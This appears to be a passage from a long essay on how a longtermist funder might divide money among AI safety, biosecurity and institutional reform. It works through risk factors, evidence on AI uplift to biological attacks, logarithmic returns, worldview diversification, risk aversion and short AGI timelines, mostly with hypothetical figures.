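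A serious risk factor can matter as much as a direct threat. In a hypothetical example, the chance of war between great powers this century is 20%. AI risk is 18% and biological risk is 7% if the war happens, compared with 8% and 2% if it doesn't. The average risks are still 10% and 3%, but the chance of survival is 76% with the war and 90% without it. Halving the chance of war raises the overall chance of survival by about 1.4 percentage points, roughly as much as halving biological risk.

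This is a stronger argument for institutional work than the 5% reform. On these invented figures, a $50 million diplomatic programme that cut the chance of war from 20% to 19.9% would cost about $36 million per basis point, which is cheap by the standards of most longtermist funders. But the estimate depends on how much war raises the other risks and how much the programme reduces the chance of war, and nobody has good evidence on either. Closer international ties can also add risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that greater dependence between countries may let failures spread more easily if governments manage it badly.

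### How AI changes biological risk

The link between AI and biology has more direct evidence. The Australian Treasury lecture cites a study that found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people. Leigh concludes that attackers had tried repeatedly but lacked the ability to do more. AI might give attackers some of that ability. Language models can explain specialist knowledge to non-specialists, and biological design tools can help skilled users find proteins or mutations with particular properties.

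AI models have already outperformed experts on written tests about planning laboratory work and finding out why an experiment failed. In 2025, according to Coefficient Giving, GPT-5 reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse.

That year the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters how such abilities would affect the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that an AI system matched a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. Coefficient Giving reports that leading models reached some of those abilities within months of the survey. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models, together with compulsory screening of DNA orders, would reduce the risk to about 0.4%.

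These are forecasts, and they assume that success on a test translates into success in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested that assumption directly by randomly assigning 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Earlier studies of hands-on work had involved ten people or fewer, or had been brief.

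The models made no clear difference to how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. About 5% of the group with AI completed it, compared with 7% or so of the group without. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible effects ranged from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

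The trial is better evidence than the survey about what novices could do with the models of mid-2025. It gives a funder reason to doubt that models with high test scores had already made beginners dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already know how to handle cells and might need help with only one difficult step. The participants also used general language models, not specialised design tools like the ones Microsoft researchers used to redesign toxins, and developers have released much more capable models since.

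The trial's figure of 1.4 and the survey's fivefold increase measure different things. An attacker has to complete a series of tasks, so modest improvements at each step can multiply. If AI made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole series would be about 5.4 times as likely to succeed. The trial provides no evidence of such an increase, since slightly fewer people in the AI group completed the core sequence, but too few people succeeded in either group to rule one out.

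### Which grants to plan together

If AI makes biological attacks easier, some AI safety grants also reduce biological risk, and a funder that scores the two areas separately may count the same benefit twice. Suppose biological risk totals three points, one of which comes from attacks that depend on AI assistance. Safeguards on AI models would stop half of those attacks, and so would screening DNA orders, so each would remove 0.5 points by itself. If they fail independently, the second one funded would remove only 0.25 points, for a total of 0.75, because the first would already stop half of the attacks that the second would stop.

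Other projects are worth more together than separately. Tests of which biological tasks AI models can do are more useful if DNA suppliers learn from the results what to look for. A rule requiring AI companies to report suspected attackers helps only if somebody is ready to investigate. In each case, one person should assess both parts of the plan, or the two teams should at least share their assumptions about how an attack would happen.

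This supports a joint programme on AI and biology, but it covers a fairly small part of either field. Resolution's mathematical work on alignment has little to do with pathogens. A stockpile of respirators protects workers whether or not an attacker used AI. Separate teams with separate budgets can make most such grants without losing much, as long as the biosecurity team has the AI team's forecasts. If AI raises biological risk from 1% to 3%, a respirator programme that removes a tenth of that risk removes 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.1, and should get more money.

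Some grants for better institutions belong in the joint programme too. Making DNA screening compulsory requires legislation, and government testers can examine dangerous AI abilities that companies shouldn't discuss in public. A citizens' assembly for future generations or a general forecasting office has no comparable link to AI or biological risk. The best argument for planning them together with AI and biosecurity work is that they might reduce a risk factor such as war, but their supporters haven't yet shown how large that effect is.

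## How diminishing returns set the shares

Separate teams can plan most AI and biosecurity grants, but someone still has to decide how much money each team gets. This decision is easiest to understand if we assume the funder knows how much good each area would do at every level of spending. No real funder knows this, and doubts about the figures may change the answer. But the assumption is enough to explain why a funder might support three areas while believing that one matters most.

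### The last dollar in each area

A funder does the most good when the last dollar it spends in each area it supports does equal good. If the last dollar spent on biosecurity does twice as much good as the last dollar spent on AI safety, the funder should move money to biosecurity until the two are equal. The gap narrows as money moves because the funder has to accept weaker biosecurity grants and give up stronger AI safety grants. An area should get no money if its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

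Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy applied this rule to global health, which it handled separately from catastrophic risks. In her example, a grantmaker chooses between saving children from malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and saving children from cancer in the United States. Preventive malaria drugs cost about $5 to $6.50 per child each year, far less than cancer treatment, so the grantmaker should begin with malaria. It should fund cancer treatment only when the cheap malaria opportunities have run out and another dollar would save no more children from malaria than from cancer. Oehlsen adds that no existing philanthropic organisation is large enough to reach that point.

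Following the rule can therefore mean putting everything into one area. Existential risk reduction is a much smaller field than malaria control, so a large foundation is more likely to use up the best opportunities in one part of it.

### The split under logarithmic returns

Returns are logarithmic if every doubling of spending does the same amount of good. Let *x* be the total that everyone spends on an area and *w* a weight for that area. The total good done is *w* ln(*x*), plus a constant that doesn't affect how to divide the money, and the next dollar adds *w*/*x*.

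The weight comes from the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness, in which the value of the next dollar is the product of all three. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that neglectedness is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is spending on the problem. If importance and tractability stay constant as *x* grows, the value of the next dollar is also proportional to 1/*x*, so returns are logarithmic and the weight is proportional to importance times tractability.

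With three areas and a total of *X* dollars, the problem is to maximise

*w*₁ ln(*x*₁) + *w*₂ ln(*x*₂) + *w*₃ ln(*x*₃), where *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ = *X*

At the best split, the next dollar does equal good everywhere:

*w*₁/*x*₁ = *w*₂/*x*₂ = *w*₃/*x*₃

Spending on each area is therefore proportional to its weight, and an area's share of the money equals its share of the weights:

*x*₁ = *X* × *w*₁/(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃)

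Suppose the weights are 6 for AI safety, 3 for biosecurity and 1 for institutions, and the world has $1,000 million to spend. The targets are $600 million, $300 million and $100 million. At those levels another $1 million does 0.01 units of good in any of the three, since 6/600, 3/300 and 1/100 all equal 0.01. If the world had twice as much money, all three targets would double and the shares would stay the same.

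### What other funders already pay for

These targets are for all funders' combined spending, so one funder's grants can be split very differently. Suppose other funders already spend $650 million on AI safety, $80 million on biosecurity and $50 million on institutions, and a new funder has $220 million. The total is again $1,000 million, but AI safety already has more than its target, and the new funder can't move the excess elsewhere. It should give nothing to AI safety and divide its money so that total spending on the other two areas matches the ratio of their weights, 3 to 1. Those areas will have $350 million between them, so their targets become $262.5 million and $87.5 million. The funder reaches them by giving $182.5 million to biosecurity and $37.5 million to institutions.

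The best split also changes with the size of the funder's budget:

| New funder's budget | To AI safety | To biosecurity | To institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0 | $1 million | 0 |
| $70 million | 0 | $70 million | 0 |
| $220 million | 0 | $182.5 million | $37.5 million |
| $500 million | $118 million | $304 million | $78 million |

Before the new funder gives anything, $1 million does about 0.038 units of good in biosecurity, 0.02 in institutions and 0.009 in AI safety. Biosecurity remains the best use of extra money until it has received another $70 million, and the new funder should give AI safety nothing until it has given the other two causes about $303 million. A foundation may therefore spend most of its money on biosecurity even if it thinks AI safety is twice as important.

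A funder also has to reconsider its shares when another funder disappears. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) says that Open Philanthropy had expected FTX's charitable fund to give tens of billions of dollars to reducing catastrophic risks. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy cut its forecast of future spending on these risks by more than half. It assumes logarithmic returns where it has no clear data, and under that assumption halving *x* doubles *w*/*x*. It therefore expected the next dollar to do more than twice as much good as before, which strengthened the case for moving money into the field.

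### Why a small donor should pick one area

The donor with $1 million gives it all to biosecurity because her gift is too small to change which area is best. It raises biosecurity spending from $80 million to $81 million, and the value of the next dollar there falls by only about 1%. That value would have to fall by nearly half before the next dollar did as much good in institutions.

The economist Steven Landsburg made this argument about charity in general in a 1997 Slate article. A donor who thinks one cause deserves her first $100 should usually think it deserves her second $100 too, because her first gift has hardly made the problem smaller. *Counterfactual Giving* starts from a similar premise. The median American lawyer earned $145,760 in 2023, when Americans gave $557 billion to charity. Donating that whole salary would have raised the total by less than 0.00003%, so it is reasonable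 to assume that doubling an ordinary gift doubles the good it does. Spending on oneself is different, since a $4,000 laptop isn't four times as nice as a $1,000 one.

The argument is weaker for a donor who supports a small organisation. If a new research group needs only $300,000, the donor with $1 million can provide all of it and should then look for something else to fund.

Giving to the best area can also go wrong if many donors do it at once. Suppose 220 people with $1 million each see that biosecurity is the best area and all give to it. Biosecurity spending rises to $300 million, where another $1 million does 0.01 units of good. Institutions still have $50 million, and another $1 million there does 0.02 units. The last few donors would have done about twice as much good by giving to institutions.

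The group could have diversified with hardly anyone splitting her gift. If the donors had given one after another and watched the totals, the first 70 would have chosen biosecurity and the rest would have divided between the two areas, each giving everything to one. Lightcone Commons lets its participants take turns for much the same reason. A small donor who can't watch the totals needs to know what others are about to give, as well as what they have already given.

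### If returns fall more slowly

Returns may fall faster or slower than logarithmically. If the next dollar does *w*/*x*^*k* units of good, the best shares are proportional to *w*^(1/*k*). A higher *k* means that returns fall faster, and a *k* of 1 makes them logarithmic. When *k* is 0.5, total good rises with the square root of spending, so an area needs four times as much money to do twice as much good. The shares are then proportional to 6², 3² and 1². Open Philanthropy has used a *k* of 0.375 for GiveWell's recommended charities.

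Every row of the table uses weights of 6 for AI safety, 3 for biosecurity and 1 for institutions. With these weights, if spending on the three areas were equal, the next dollar would do six times as much good in AI safety as in institutions.

| *k* | AI safety | Biosecurity | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 78% | 20% | 2% |
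| 0.375 | 86% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Assuming square-root instead of logarithmic returns cuts the institutional share from a tenth to a fiftieth, even though the weight on institutions is the same. A funder and its critic may therefore agree on all the weights but disagree about the budget because they assume different rates of diminishing returns.

Misjudging the curve does less damage than these differences suggest. If returns follow the square root and the world divides its $1,000 million 60/30/10, it still does 97% of the good possible, equivalent to wasting about 5% of the money. If returns are logarithmic and the world divides the money 78/20/2, the loss is equivalent to wasting about 11%. The losses are small because, near the best split, an extra dollar does only slightly less good in an overfunded area than in an underfunded one. A funder can therefore adopt rough shares and put its remaining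 effort into finding better grants within each area.

Returns may also fall at different speeds in different areas. Suppose that returns are logarithmic for AI safety and biosecurity but follow the square root of spending for institutions, and that the best split of $1,000 million is still 60/30/10. If the total rose to $2,200 million, the best split would be $1,200 million for AI safety, $600 million for biosecurity and $400 million for institutions. Spending on AI safety and biosecurity would double, while spending on institutions would quadruple, rising from 10% to 18% of the total. This would fit Ord's guess that broad work on peace and security could absorb large sums more easily than research on particular risks.

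The area with the flatter curve should also lose the most when money is short. Berger gives this as a reason a fall in Open Philanthropy's assets should affect global health more than catastrophic risks. Many global health grants are about equally cost-effective and sit close to the funding bar, so a small rise in the bar excludes a lot of them. Grants against catastrophic risks vary much more in cost-effectiveness, and most of those well above the old bar are also above the new one.

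Dickens (2016), in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?*, argues that even a large foundation should concentrate on a few causes, because returns rarely fall fast enough to justify spreading money across many. The cost of running an extra programme is another reason to concentrate. In the logarithmic example, if the funder with $220 million dropped institutions and put everything into biosecurity, it would do as much good as a funder with about $206 million that supported both. It should therefore drop institutions if an institutional team and its research would cost more than the $14 million difference. This threshold is specific to the example, but every funder faces a similar calculation, and a smaller one is less likely to find that a third team is worth its cost.

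### Evidence for logarithmic returns

The theoretical case begins with problems that nobody knows how to solve. It is fairly easy to estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop, but Cotton-Barratt points out that nobody can say, even to the nearest factor of ten, how hard it is to build a useful fusion reactor or write down a precise description of human values. He assumes that such a problem has a difficulty *D*, and that the world solves it once spending reaches *D* and not before. If *D* is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*, the chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* is

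ln(*z*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

Suppose a safety problem could cost anywhere from $10 million to $100 billion to solve. That range spans four factors of ten. If each has a 25% chance of containing the true cost, each doubling of spending adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $10 million to $20 million adds as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, which costs a hundred times more. An extra $100 million adds about 1 percentage point if the world has already spent $1 billion, but only 0.1 points if it has spent $10 billion.

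Those are estimates made before the work begins. If the world has spent $1 billion and failed, the easy half of the range is ruled out and the remaining half becomes twice as likely. The next $100 million then has about a 2% chance of success instead of 1%. The formula also assumes the problem can be solved, so the chances are lower if it might not be.

The same curve can also arise across a whole field, because some problems are harder to solve than others. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable to solve. If it starts with the easiest, it will spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten, for the same benefit each time. Cotton-Barratt (2015) calls this pattern the "law of logarithmic returns" in *Part 4* of a series on setting priorities.

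Cotton-Barratt checked whether the law of logarithmic returns depends on researchers knowing which problems are easy. In one test, a field had 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers worked on all of them at once. Under logarithmic returns, doubling the total work from 1,000 units to 2,000 would halve the value of the next unit. The value fell by a factor of only 1.4 with 100 problems, and by a factor of 1.9 with 200. The law is therefore a reasonable approximation until the field begins to run out of problems. It fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others. This may be true of AI safety, since a reliable way of controlling very capable systems could be worth more than everything else the field produces. The model of a single hard problem would then suit AI safety better.

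Some historical evidence supports logarithmic returns. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries come at a steady rate while the resources used grow exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has followed a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt notes that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only cause. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones.

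That exception matters because AI safety and catastrophic biosecurity are young fields. If the square root suits them better, the invented weights would give shares closer to 78/20/2 than to 60/30/10. But Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that counting good researchers is an indirect way to measure progress, and none of this evidence comes from grants to reduce existential risk.

In medicine, a weight can at least be estimated from past progress. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, so each 3% increase in spending buys about 0.6 months. Existential risk reduction has no comparable data, since nobody has measured how the risk changed as spending grew.

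### When returns rise before they fall

The rule about the last dollar assumes that returns fall from the start. Suppose a funder has $10 million, and each of two bills will pass only if a campaign spends $10 million on it. If the funder gives each campaign $5 million, the last dollar does equal good in both, as the rule requires, but only because it does none in either, and neither bill passes. The funder should choose one bill and pay for its whole campaign.

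Uncertainty about the threshold smooths the curve but doesn't remove the problem. If a bill might need anything from $5 million to $15 million, the first $5 million achieves nothing by itself, and each million after that adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. A donor with $1 million should not start such a campaign alone, but could do a lot of good by joining one that has already raised $5 million.

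A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens also has a minimum size, because it needs a secure building and trained staff before it can do its first experiment. If it would cost $40 million, the funder with $220 million has to compare the whole project with the best other use of that money. Taking $40 million from its biosecurity and institutional grants would lose about 0.49 units of good, so the laboratory should get the money only if it would do more good than that. Forty donors with $1 million each could fund the laboratory together, although none of them could usefully fund it alone.

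New fields can also have rising returns at first. A lone researcher has nobody to check her work or train her successors, and a second one makes the first more productive. Cotton-Barratt accepts that the logarithmic pattern breaks down at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher than it predicts, and near the end, when they may be lower. The formula gives infinite value to the first dollar in an area with no money, which is plainly wrong. The curve is useful for a field that already has some researchers and organisations. A funder thinking of starting a new field should assess the whole plan, including the cost of reaching a workable size.

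### Spending now or later

A funder can treat each year like a separate area. It should move money between years until the last dollar spent in each does equal good, after allowing for investment returns. At 5% a year, a dollar grows to about $1.10 in two years, so waiting is worthwhile if a dollar spent then will do at least 91% as much good as one spent now.

Growth in other donors' spending can easily outweigh the interest earned by waiting. If total spending on an area doubles over the two years and returns are logarithmic, each later dollar will do half as much good, so the invested $1.10 will achieve only 55% of what $1 would achieve today. Coefficient Giving expects philanthropic money for AI safety and biosecurity to grow, though it isn't sure by how much or when. It also favours spending early because organisations need time to hire, expand and plan. Suppose a group of 10 researchers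 can grow by half each year without lowering its standards. If the money arrives now, the group will have about 22 people in two years. If it arrives only then, the group will still have 10 people and won't be able to use a sudden large donation well.

The possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon strengthens the case. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it arrives in three years, after the world has spent $1 billion on safety, and a 90% chance that it arrives in fifteen years, after the world has spent $10 billion. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar does ten times as much good in the early case because less other work will have been done. A project that helps only in the early case is slightly more valuable than an otherwise equal one that helps only in the late case, even though the early case is one-ninth as likely.

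However, a funder that spends too fast has to accept weak grants, and it may learn which approaches work by waiting. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) reported that Good Ventures was approaching a level of spending consistent with its founders' wish to spend down their fortune. A foundation in that position can still make grants sooner, but only by giving less later.

Timing also affects the shares, because some work keeps its value longer. A mathematical proof or an adaptable vaccine method remains useful for years, so *x* should include what other donors have already spent on such work and what they will spend before anyone needs it. A disease-monitoring network needs new money every year, so each year has its own *x*. If rich AI employees soon give large sums to AI safety, a donor who funds research now that could have waited will mostly have paid for work those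 employees would have funded. The donor would do better to fund AI work that has to happen this year, or biosecurity if the new donors are likely to neglect it.

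## Whether uncertainty is a reason to spread the money

Being unsure which area is best doesn't by itself make it better to fund all of them. Funders have only rough guesses about what each area would achieve, so they can't work out the best split, and many feel safer backing several areas in case one of the guesses is wrong.

### The expected-value case against spreading

Suppose a funder can afford one of two programmes. One is certain to remove 10 basis points of existential risk. The other has an even chance of removing 24 basis points or none, so it removes 12 on average. A funder who counts every basis point equally should choose the second programme, although it may well achieve nothing. Splitting the money equally would remove either 5 or 17 basis points, if half the money buys half the effect. That narrows the range of results but lowers the average to 11.

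The case against playing safe is stronger than it looks, because a basis point of existential risk is itself a probability. If the risk starts at 10%, the certain programme reduces it to 9.9%. The uncertain programme either leaves it at 10% or reduces it to 9.76%, for an average of 9.88%. Humanity is therefore more likely to survive under the uncertain programme, and a funder who cares only about survival should choose it even if she hates gambling. The certain programme is also a gamble, because there is a 99.9% chance that it makes no difference to whether humanity survives.

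Holden Karnofsky accepted most of this reasoning when he set out Open Philanthropy's approach in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), but he still thought, for other reasons, that a large foundation should spread its money.

### Worldview diversification

Karnofsky uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving. One worldview might favour providing malaria nets, another improving the treatment of farmed chickens, and another reducing catastrophic risks. People with different worldviews may disagree about facts, morality, or how to reason when the evidence is poor. Worldview diversification means putting substantial money behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

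Karnofsky's argument assumes that the funder is deeply unsure which worldview is best, and could imagine any of several coming out ahead after more careful thought. It also assumes that returns diminish steeply. He guessed that once a foundation was giving tens of millions of dollars a year to a cause such as AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good.

Suppose a funder with $100 million is choosing among ten worldviews. The first $10 million does 5 units of good under the most promising worldview and 1 unit under each of the others. Because returns diminish, putting all $100 million behind the most promising one does 10 units of good, while putting $10 million behind each does 14. The even split does more good unless the first $10 million does at least nine times as much under the most promising worldview as under each of the others. If it did 100 times as much,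 concentrating the money would do 200 units of good and spreading it would do 109. Karnofsky agrees that differences this large probably outweigh diminishing returns.

Spreading the money does more good because returns diminish, not because the funder is uncertain. If returns were constant, concentrating would do 50 units of good and spreading 14, however unsure the funder was. Uncertainty matters here only because it brings the estimates closer together. If a funder thinks one worldview has a 10% chance of being 50 times as good as the others and a 90% chance of being equally good, that worldview is about six times as good on average. That difference is small enough that an even split does more good than giving that worldview all the money.

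This calculation needs a common unit of good, and there may not be one. Suppose a funder thinks a chicken's life might matter a hundredth as much as a human's or not at all, with equal probability. If the funder measures good in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.005 on average, and helping billions of chickens looks very important. If it measures good in chicken lives, a human is worth either 100 chickens or infinitely many, so the average is infinite and the chickens hardly count. The choice of unit reverses the result even though the funder's beliefs are the same.

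Karnofsky's other main argument doesn't need a common unit. Suppose ten people with different values have to agree on how to spend a fortune before they know which of them will receive it. If the winner spends everything on her own cause, each person has a one in ten chance of getting 2 units of good for her cause, or 0.2 units in expectation. If they agree to fund all ten causes equally, each is sure of 1 unit. They should all accept the deal, although the winner will later achieve only half of what she could have done for her own cause. A funder who is torn between several sets of values can treat them like the ten people. But nobody made this agreement, so a funder who is confident in one set of values may see no reason to honour it.

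### Worldviews inside a longtermist budget

These arguments support splitting money between existential risk and malaria nets more strongly than they support splitting it between AI safety, biosecurity and institutions. By 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to divide its money into several pots, one for the long-term future and others for people and animals living in the next few decades. It planned to judge every grant in the long-term pot by how much the grant improved civilisation's prospects, so AI safety and biosecurity grants would compete on the same terms.

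A longtermist who can't decide whether AI or engineered pandemics are more dangerous is mainly unsure about facts, and she can average the estimates. If she gives equal weight to the experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, her estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 should be about 1.7% from AI and 0.5% from engineered pandemics. She doesn't need to spend half her money as the experts would and half as the superforecasters would.

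Some disagreements among longtermists are moral, however. A funder drawn to MacAskill's case for improving the quality of the future, as well as the chance of survival, might reserve some money for institutions. Rethink Priorities suggests another approach, in which funders would divide their money among moral theories according to each theory's support in the effective altruism movement. Virtue ethics, which 7.3% of the movement endorses, would then get a share, and its supporters might spend it on better institutional decision-making, to promote wisdom and integrity.

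Rethink Priorities lists many other ways to define worldviews, including by attitudes to risk, standards of evidence, and beliefs about whether AI alignment is achievable. The choice of definition can change the budget a great deal. If a foundation gives equal shares to global health, animal welfare and longtermism, longtermist work gets a third of the money. If it then splits longtermism into AI safety, biosecurity and institutional improvement, and treats each as a separate worldview, longtermist work gets three of the five shares, even though the foundation has learned nothing new about the world. Karnofsky did not propose equal shares, but he had no detailed method for setting unequal ones.

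Fixed shares can also prevent useful trades. Suppose longtermist grants do three times as much good this year as next year, while global health grants do equal good in both. If the global health team lends the longtermist team $10 million now and gets $20 million back next year, both can do more good. The longtermist team repays $20 million for a loan that does as much good as $30 million would next year, and the global health team doubles the money it lent. Open Philanthropy considered similar arrangements, such as giving the long-term pot more money if the risk of civilisation's collapse turned out to be above some agreed level.

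The AI and biosecurity teams of a longtermist foundation have even less reason to keep fixed shares of the budget. They have the same goal, so both should want to move money to wherever it reduces existential risk most. Stable budgets help specialists hire and plan, which is a reason to change the shares gradually.

### Two kinds of risk aversion

A funder could reject the rule of always choosing the option with the highest average outcome. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) gives the example of a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has a higher average, 50, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

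The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits this choice. For a gamble with a worse result *u*₁, and a probability *p* of a better result *u*₂, the value is

*u*₁ + *R*(*p*) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁)

*R* represents the person's attitude to risk. If *R*(*p*) equals *p*, the formula gives the ordinary average. A risk-averse person's *R*(*p*) is lower than *p*, so she gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case. If *R*(*p*) is *p*^1.5, an even chance gets a weight of 0.35, and the second reserve is worth about 35 species to the birdwatcher.

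Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, argues that risk aversion can be a good reason to divide money between charities. Suppose a donor has $2 million, and each of two charities has an independent 50% chance of doing 1 unit of good per million. Giving it all to one charity does either 0 or 2 units, which is worth 0.71 under the formula with *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5. Giving a million to each has a 75% chance of doing at least 1 unit and a 25% chance of doing 2, which is worth 0.77. Both options average 1 unit, so a risk-averse donor should divide the money.

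That calculation leaves out everything else that might happen in the world. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between two things a donor might fear, that the world will go badly and that her own money will achieve nothing.

The two fears can lead to opposite choices. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and the future will be worth 20 units if it is hard and 60 if it is easy. An AI safety programme adds 10 units if AI is hard to control and nothing if it is easy. A biosecurity programme adds nothing if AI is hard to control and 11 units if it is easy, because people saved from a pandemic then have a long future ahead of them.

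| Funder's choice | Future if AI is hard to control | Future if AI is easy to control | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to AI safety | 30 | 60 | 5 |
| All to biosecurity | 20 | 71 | 5.5 |
| Half to each | 25 | 65.5 | 5.25 |

A funder who wants to do the most good on average should give everything to biosecurity. One who mainly wants to avoid making no difference should split the money evenly, because she will then add at least 5 units whatever happens. One who mainly wants to avoid a bad future should give everything to AI safety, because this does the most good in the case where the future is worst.

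Greaves and colleagues argue that the wish to make a difference conflicts with true benevolence. In one of their examples, two people each choose between a safe project that saves slightly fewer than two lives and a risky one that saves either four or none. If both take the risk, exactly one project is certain to succeed, so they save four lives. But if each wants to be sure of making a difference, they may both choose the safe project and together save fewer than four. Foundations could make the same mistake by avoiding two rival approaches to AI safety if they knew that one of them had to work.

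The wish to make a difference is also an odd reason to fund existential risk reduction. Greaves and colleagues describe a donor whose $1,000 might have a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction. If she wants to be fairly sure of having helped someone, she should give to global health. A longtermist funder with a milder form of this wish might favour air cleaners and protective equipment, which Rethink Priorities considers safer bets because their effects are predictable and they are unlikely to backfire. Such a funder would have less reason to pay for a citizens' assembly or a proof about AI.

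Fear of a bad future is easier to defend on moral grounds, but philosophers disagree about whether donors should act on it. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people may avoid risks in their own lives but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. Pettigrew disagrees, and imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. The leader has to decide whether to go on and can't consult the others, but she knows that five would accept the risk of serious injury and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that someone who chooses for a group should give extra weight to its more cautious members.

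His own calculation shows how much this could change longtermist giving. He assumes that humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion years of great happiness and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of equally great misery. A charity that prevents extinction makes both futures slightly more likely. On average it does a lot of good, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. But when *R*(*p*) is *p*^1.5, the weight on the happy future falls to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable one rises to about 1 in 6.7 million. Under that rule, hastening extinction would be better than preventing it.

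Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the moral assumptions, and does not say which conclusion is right. The result also depends on probabilities he made up. If the miserable future had a 1 in a billion chance, the same rule would favour preventing extinction. A funder who took the argument seriously would put more money into preventing the worst futures, such as a permanent and cruel dictatorship, and less into measures that only help humanity survive, so the argument gives it no reason to divide its money evenly.

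People may also dislike ambiguity, preferring known probabilities to unknown ones. Greaves and colleagues give an example relevant to institutional grants. Someone can build contacts with one or both parties before an election that either could win, then use those contacts to improve the winner's policies. If she dislikes ambiguity about her own influence, she should approach both parties. If she dislikes ambiguity about how the country will fare, she should work only with the party that would govern worse, to narrow the gap between the possible results.

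### Learning from small grants

A funder can have a good reason to support an area that looks second-best if the results of the grants might change its mind. Suppose AI safety grants do 1 unit of good per million dollars, while institutional grants have a 20% chance of doing 3 units per million and an 80% chance of doing 0.25, for an average of 0.8. If returns do not diminish in either area, a funder that could decide only once should give everything to AI safety.

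But suppose the funder can spend $5 million on a trial of institutional grants this year and $50 million wherever it likes next year. The trial loses 1 unit of good in expectation, because the money would have done slightly more in AI safety. There is a 20% chance that institutional grants do 3 units of good per million dollars. If the trial shows that they do, the funder can move the whole $50 million to them and gain 100 units. A trial that is sure to reveal the truth therefore gains 20 units in expectation, and one with only a 5% chance of revealing it would still make up for the lost unit.

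The trial wastes money if the funder can't tell within the year whether the grants worked, which is likely with something like a citizens' assembly. It also isn't worthwhile if the funder has little left to spend afterwards. With $2 million to move instead of $50 million, even a perfectly informative trial would gain only 0.8 units and cost 1. A small donor should usually learn from other people's grants, and Karnofsky did not recommend worldview diversification to someone giving $100,000 a year.

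The chance to learn is a better reason to make small grants in several areas than to give each area a large permanent share of the money. Once a funder knows that one area is better, it should move the money there. It may still want to keep specialists in the other areas, since its opinion could change again and expertise takes years to build. Karnofsky reported in 2016 that he had recently changed his mind about three issues that greatly affected his choice of causes. He thought a cause benefited hugely from having one full-time person, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback, and much less from adding more people. Keeping that much expertise in biosecurity or institutions would cost a large foundation very little.

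Karnofsky also hoped that spreading money would make it easier to judge a foundation's record. If a foundation backs one cause with a 10% chance of success, failure is little evidence of poor judgement. If it backs ten independent causes with the same odds, it has a 65% chance of at least one success, so ten failures would be a warning. This works less well for existential risk, because nobody can see a catastrophe that didn't happen. A foundation that wants to learn from its record may learn more by funding criminal justice reform, which Karnofsky chose partly for its faster results, than by funding a third way of reducing existential risk.

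### If powerful AI is only a few years away

In March 2025, the careers charity 80,000 Hours decided to put its new effort into AI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives the charity's three reasons. It thinks it plausible that by 2030 companies will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It also thinks that the risks are large and that few people are working to reduce them. The charity kept its existing material on other problems available.

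A funder could take the argument further and give nearly everything to AI safety. Suppose that AGI arrives in five years with a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that if humanity survives, AI quickly produces defences against every dangerous pathogen. Today's biosecurity grants would then matter for only five years. If biological risk is 3% a century and spread evenly over time, the risk over those five years is about 0.15%, compared with 10% from AI. The case for funding slow institutional reforms would be even weaker.

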